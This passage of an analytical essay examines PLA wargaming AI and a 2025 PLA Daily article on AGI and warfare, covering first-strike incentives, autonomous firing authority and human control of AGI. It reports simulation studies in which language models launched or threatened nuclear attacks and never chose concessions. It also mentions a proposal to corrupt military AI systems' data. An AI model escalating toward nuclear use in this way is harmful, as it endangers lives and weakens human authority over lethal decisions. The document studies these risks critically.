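Wargaming has continued to spread through the PLA. China Central Television reported on a display in Xuchang, Henan province, where 20 units and academies from across the armed forces showed their games. The report is probably from 2025, because the ninth of the national competitions that began in 2017 had just ended. It said a large-scale pilot was in its first year. The display included dozens of systems built on the principle of "one war, one game", with common standards but separate rules for each type of battle.

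More games should produce more records for training AI, which would ease the shortage of data. But the games' different rules could limit the benefit, because a program trained on one game may do badly in another. In 2021, Yin and colleagues had proposed research on large pretrained models, the type of system behind AI chatbots, as a possible solution. They cited GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and suggested that the variety of wargame scenarios could in theory provide many different training environments. Their proposal came before the much stronger models of the following years.

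Chinese researchers are also working on software that recommends plans to commanders. *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI methods into those that search through possible plans, those that reason from stored knowledge, and those that learn from data. It compares their strengths and weaknesses and the situations each one suits. The journal received the review in October 2023, almost two and a half years before publishing it, so it is a poor guide to the newest models.

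Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese military analyst, argued in January 2025 that the PLA overestimates AI. In 2019, China Brief had raised the narrower concern that the PLA might trust lessons from AI wargames too much. The criticism applies less to Yin and colleagues, who listed the unsolved problems in detail, and to Hu, who welcomed AlphaGo's methods but treated situation assessment as a bottleneck. But an officer who knew only that Prophet had won seven games to one could easily expect too much of AI.

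Some Taiwanese analysts see more danger in underestimating these systems. Chang wrote that Prophet and another program, "War Skull" (戰顱), could greatly speed up the PLA's decisions and fill gaps in its picture of the battlefield, helping it find forces that Taiwan's military had hidden. If he is right, these programs can already do part of what Hu wanted from situation assessment. Chang recommended that Taiwan's navy corrupt the data the programs rely on and use tactical deception against them.

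## The 2025 article on artificial general intelligence and war

Hu's papers on AlphaGo dealt with what a program would need to help a commander. In "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (AGI带来的战争思考), he and Rong Ming asked how AGI would affect war itself. PLA Daily (解放军报), the PLA's official newspaper, printed the article on 21 January 2025. It filled page 7, in the Military Forum section, and belonged to a column on intelligentized warfare that had passed 70 instalments by April 2023.

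The paper's readers are mostly serving members of the PLA and the People's Armed Police, and its editors check that what they print agrees with military and Party positions. That review limits what contributors can write, but passing it does not make their opinions PLA policy. Editors can approve a speculative essay simply because they find nothing objectionable in it, and this one consists largely of questions, several of which Rong and Hu left open. The article also may not reflect Hu's view alone, since Rong is listed first and nothing shows who wrote which passage.

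### Five questions

Rong and Hu began by rejecting the view that AGI is merely an "enabling" (赋能) technology, one that improves existing weapons without causing a military revolution. The Chinese term is common in government plans for spreading digital technology through the economy. They argued that AGI would react faster and know more than people do and, more importantly, would speed up science and technology in general. They also listed current military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis, training and logistics, and wrote that "enabling" could hardly sum them up. The list is weak evidence, because someone who holds the enabling view could accept every item on it. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, came close to that view, arguing that AGI would add to the existing security landscape much as earlier non-kinetic technologies did. The point about science is a better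 answer to Dumbacher, but Rong and Hu gave it only one sentence.

The hope that AGI would end war is based on the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will. Rong and Hu accepted that AGI could prevent many misjudgements, but replied that some wars have other causes and that uncertainty is part of war. They added that AGI would create new uncertainty, which they called an "artificial intelligence fog", because people cannot see how it reaches its conclusions and have no experience of using it in war. They expected AGI to spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and thought some countries would probably field AGI weapons before the technology was mature.

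They did not say clearly whether AGI would be the ultimate deterrent, which they defined as a threat so powerful that nobody can carry it out, as with nuclear weapons under mutually assured destruction. They wrote that AGI would act fast and without empathy, which might make it frightening, but that nobody has enough experience of it to judge its strength, and that much would depend on who had the authority to fire.

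Rong and Hu argued that the form of war may change but its essence remains. Even a war between machines, perhaps without bloodshed, would aim to make the enemy submit. In a note above the article, the editor wrote that technology had changed neither war's violence nor its coercive purpose. Rong and Hu defended the coercive purpose but left open whether force still belonged in the definition. They also placed the essence of war in "human nature", a product of culture, history, behaviour and values, without explaining how this fits with the idea of making an enemy submit. Among the questions they left unanswered was whether a wargame could settle a war before it started, which is odd given that Hu had spent two decades building wargames. The convoy example gives one reason to doubt that it could, because neither side has to accept a simulation's odds as the result.

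The article's last question was whether AGI would overturn the theory of war. Rong and Hu thought large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, might improve the theory by connecting fields that specialists keep apart. They expected no more than that because the science of war is also practical, and AGI is, in their view, "fundamentally incapable" of grasping its practical side. They offered no argument for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with the editor's definition of AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. Nearly all serving PLA officers have also learned about war only from books and exercises. The claim would have been easier to defend if limited to AI trained only on wargames, because such AI inherits the games' mistakes. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, Zweibelson (2026) predicted an immediate and total disruption of strategic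 thought.

### From offensive advantage to a first strike

Under the question about ending war, Rong and Hu argued that AGI could make war more likely. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. AGI makes autonomous weapons fast and lets them attack in swarms, so attack becomes easier than defence.
2. When attack is easier than defence, a country that waits may lose, so its best defence is to strike first.
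3. Each country knows that its rival faces the same temptation. Preparations that one side makes for its own safety therefore alarm the other, a problem known as the security dilemma.
4. The risk of war rises, even if AGI also reduces miscalculation.

The second step needs more support than Rong and Hu gave it. Suppose two countries each have 100 attack drones, and nearly every drone gets through the other side's defences. If a surprise attack destroys 90 of the enemy's drones on the ground, only ten can strike back, so going first is an advantage. If the enemy has hidden its drones well and the attack destroys only 20, 80 can strike back. Attack is easier than defence in both cases, but surprise is much less useful in the second.

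In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar point about nuclear arsenals. Nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and a single one that gets through could do intolerable damage, so Weisiger could hardly imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. Weisiger also doubted the first step, because opponents learn to be unpredictable and even a perfect intelligence would therefore lose a good part of the time. New weapons also provoke countermeasures, such as the jamming and nets that both sides in Ukraine use against drones. In the longer term, Weisiger expected advanced AI to make well-supplied defences even harder to attack. Weisiger concluded that AGI is unlikely to lead to preemptive war, against an enemy who seems about to attack, or to preventive war, against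 a rival who is growing stronger.

Weisiger's one exception was that military AI could be destabilising if leaders believed exaggerated claims about what it could do immediately. Rong and Hu feared something similar. They wrote that accurate predictions from AGI might make people overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles, and that inexperience made it easy to overestimate an enemy's AGI. Their argument therefore still holds in a weaker form, because even if a first strike would be a mistake, leaders who think otherwise may order one. The danger is greater for countries without nuclear weapons, since an attacker has less to fear from them.

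Chinese scholars have also disagreed about this. Jia and Wang (2020), in a Chinese journal of international politics, argued that AI strengthened the great powers' conventional deterrence and left nuclear stability intact. They were writing about the AI of the time, which they described as a tool for processing data under explicit rules. Ding and Jiang (2025), in a study of AI in American weapons, thought it could easily provoke preemptive nuclear strikes. They blamed the United States, whereas Rong and Hu's argument, as written, applies to any country with AGI, including China.

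### Who has the authority to fire

Rong and Hu's second argument is a dilemma about whether to let AGI weapons fire without human approval. These weapons frighten an enemy because they act quickly and decisively. If a military requires human approval, they lose much of that speed, and the deterrent effect is "greatly diminished". If it doesn't, a machine decides who lives and who dies. Rong and Hu described two arrangements, one in which humans are "in the loop" and have full oversight, and another in which they are "out of the loop" and the weapon is fully autonomous.

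The first half has some support. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cited experimental work suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), an essay in Small Wars Journal, went further and predicted defeat for any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even "on the loop", where a person supervises the weapon and can stop it.

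But deterrence does not always depend on speed. A submarine that survives an attack can deter even if its crew waits a day for orders. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They evidently do not think this ruins their deterrents. The dilemma is much harder where a delay of seconds decides the outcome, as in defence against a drone swarm. Even there, Rong and Hu left out intermediate options. For example, a military could let a system shoot down incoming missiles within a set area but forbid it to attack people. It could also keep a human supervisor "on the loop", though a supervisor with only seconds to react may provide little real oversight.

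### The study of models that launched nuclear attacks

As evidence on the second half of the dilemma, Rong and Hu mentioned wargaming research "at Cornell University" in which large models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks", even in a neutral posture. The study was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, who worked at Georgia Tech, Stanford, Northeastern University and the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, not at Cornell. They had posted the paper on a preprint server that Cornell hosts, and press reports often credited the study to Cornell as a result.

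In each simulation, a single language model played all eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model summarised the consequences. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. One scenario started with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one, called "neutral", with no conflict. Even in the neutral scenario, some countries had instructions to change the world order and others to preserve it.

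The results for the neutral scenario were:

| Model | Nuclear attacks as a share of all actions | Average number per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 20.4 |

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks in the other two scenarios either. GPT-4-Base launched far more than the other models, but it had not been trained with human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harm, and Rivera and colleagues did not consider it representative of models in public use. Rong and Hu were right that some models launched nuclear attacks in a scenario that began without a conflict, but their wording suggests a more general result than the study found. The more consistent finding was that none of the five models significantly de-escalated over the course of the simulations.

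A model's set-up also affected how far it escalated. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they lowered its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, its average escalation score fell by 48 per cent. In a separate test, they told it to think about de-escalation before acting. Its score fell by 57 per cent and it took no nuclear actions. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. Tests of one small model in one scenario are weak evidence for that conclusion, but they do show that a user can easily change the model's behaviour.

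Researchers have since tested newer models, with mixed results. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. GPT-5.2 used them in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly made its choices more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

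Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked eight models for single decisions. They collected about 380,000 answers to questions on nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, recommended such threats most often, while a third, ERNIE, chose nuclear options least often. The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

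In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models a harsher test. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose enemy could not retaliate. The instructions presented the exercise as an academic game, and the models were told that a launch would guarantee victory. Even when the country was already winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 and three other models launched every time in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent did not test Chinese, the language a PLA system would most likely use.

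These percentages do not form a trend, because Rivera and colleagues measured the share of all actions, Payne the share of games, and Jensen and colleagues the share of single answers. A model also has more chances to use nuclear weapons in a long game than in one decision. The newer results still support Rong and Hu's caution about giving AI the authority to fire, since a model's choice can depend on a deadline, the language it reasons in or chance.

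### Control and alignment

Rong and Hu also asked whether people could control an AGI more capable than themselves. They cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They added that some research teams believe humans may be unable to supervise a superintelligent AI. Hinton's remark is a reason to worry, but it does not prove that control is impossible. For instance, ministers control scientists who are cleverer than they are, though the gap in intelligence is small and the scientists live under the same laws.

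Later in the article, Rong and Hu wrote more firmly that people cannot hand all ethical, political and decision-making questions to AI, and that AI must remain under human control. They wrote that it could be a creative partner that improves officers' "tactical imagination", provided that people have "aligned" it to human values. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Rong and Hu did not explain how to achieve this or whose values they meant. The second omission matters because they had described "human nature" as partly a product of culture and history, which differ between the two sides in a war. They also never reconciled their demand for control with their doubt that control is possible. If that doubt is correct, a government would have to consider whether to build such a system at all.

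Rong and Hu wrote that AI must stay under human control because someone might misuse it in a moment of passion or impulse. The English translator found this argument strange, since the danger comes from people in the first place. Rong and Hu may have meant that institutions should restrain individuals, for example by requiring several officers to approve an attack, but they did not say so. Their other reason for human oversight was that the people who train AI pass on their biases to it. But the overseers may share those biases, so oversight by people who did not train the system would help more.

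Their closing advice was to embrace AGI boldly but with caution. They wanted stronger oversight and deeper study, and said the most urgent tasks were learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against a surprise attack by an enemy's AGI. Guarding against such an attack could start the security dilemma they described, because an enemy might see the precautions as preparation for an attack.

### Does the article show that Beijing wants AGI?

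The translator presented the article as evidence that people within the PLA's institutions were treating AGI as a "profoundly abnormal technology" by January 2025, and warned against assuming that China's top leaders never think about it. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes beyond what the article can show, since a newspaper essay by two professors is not evidence of what the Central Military Commission believes.

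Most evidence about civilian policy suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, argued that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and wants to spread it through the economy. The government's AI+ programme concentrates on adoption, and Xi did not mention AGI at a Politburo study session on AI in 2025. If Beijing were racing to build AGI, Chan would expect it to import as many advanced American chips as possible, take over computing centres and stop companies from releasing their best models openly, but he saw none of this. Its policy on open releases may be changing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) noted public reports that Beijing was considering export limits on advanced Chinese models, although the companies' leaders reported no pressure to stop releasing them openly.

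Part of the dispute is over the term 通用人工智能, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, as opposed to software built for one task. When a Politburo readout used the term in 2023, People's Daily explained it by contrast with specialised AI, which Chan took as evidence for the weaker meaning. But the passage Chan quoted also calls it "strong AI" that can generalise as a person does, so it does not show which meaning was intended. The term appeared again in March 2026 in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) called a central orienting document for policy through 2030. One commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* said the mention took up less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and another called the phrase ambiguous.

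Others see a stronger interest in AGI. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson argued that Beijing was combining AI adoption and the pursuit of AGI in one strategy. The translator replied that Johnson relied heavily on documents using the ambiguous term. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documented state support for AI in robots and drones, which China is pursuing partly as a path to AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) took a middle position, that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley.

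Rong and Hu use the term more clearly than the government does, but not entirely consistently. They gave the Chinese term once and then wrote "AGI" in Latin letters, which the translator took as a sign that they meant human-level AI. Their worries about losing control fit that reading. But they also called large language models, which already existed, "a representative form of AGI", and that is closer to the general-purpose meaning.

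The article matters in this dispute mainly because it comes from the military, which is harder for outsiders to study. The translator noted that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had found little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI effort, acknowledged that he had no view into the defence sector. Yet the translator saw no follow-up to the article. PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) likewise identified integration as the key to the PLA's goals for intelligentization, and found that many of its decision-makers were beginning to recognise how hard that would be.
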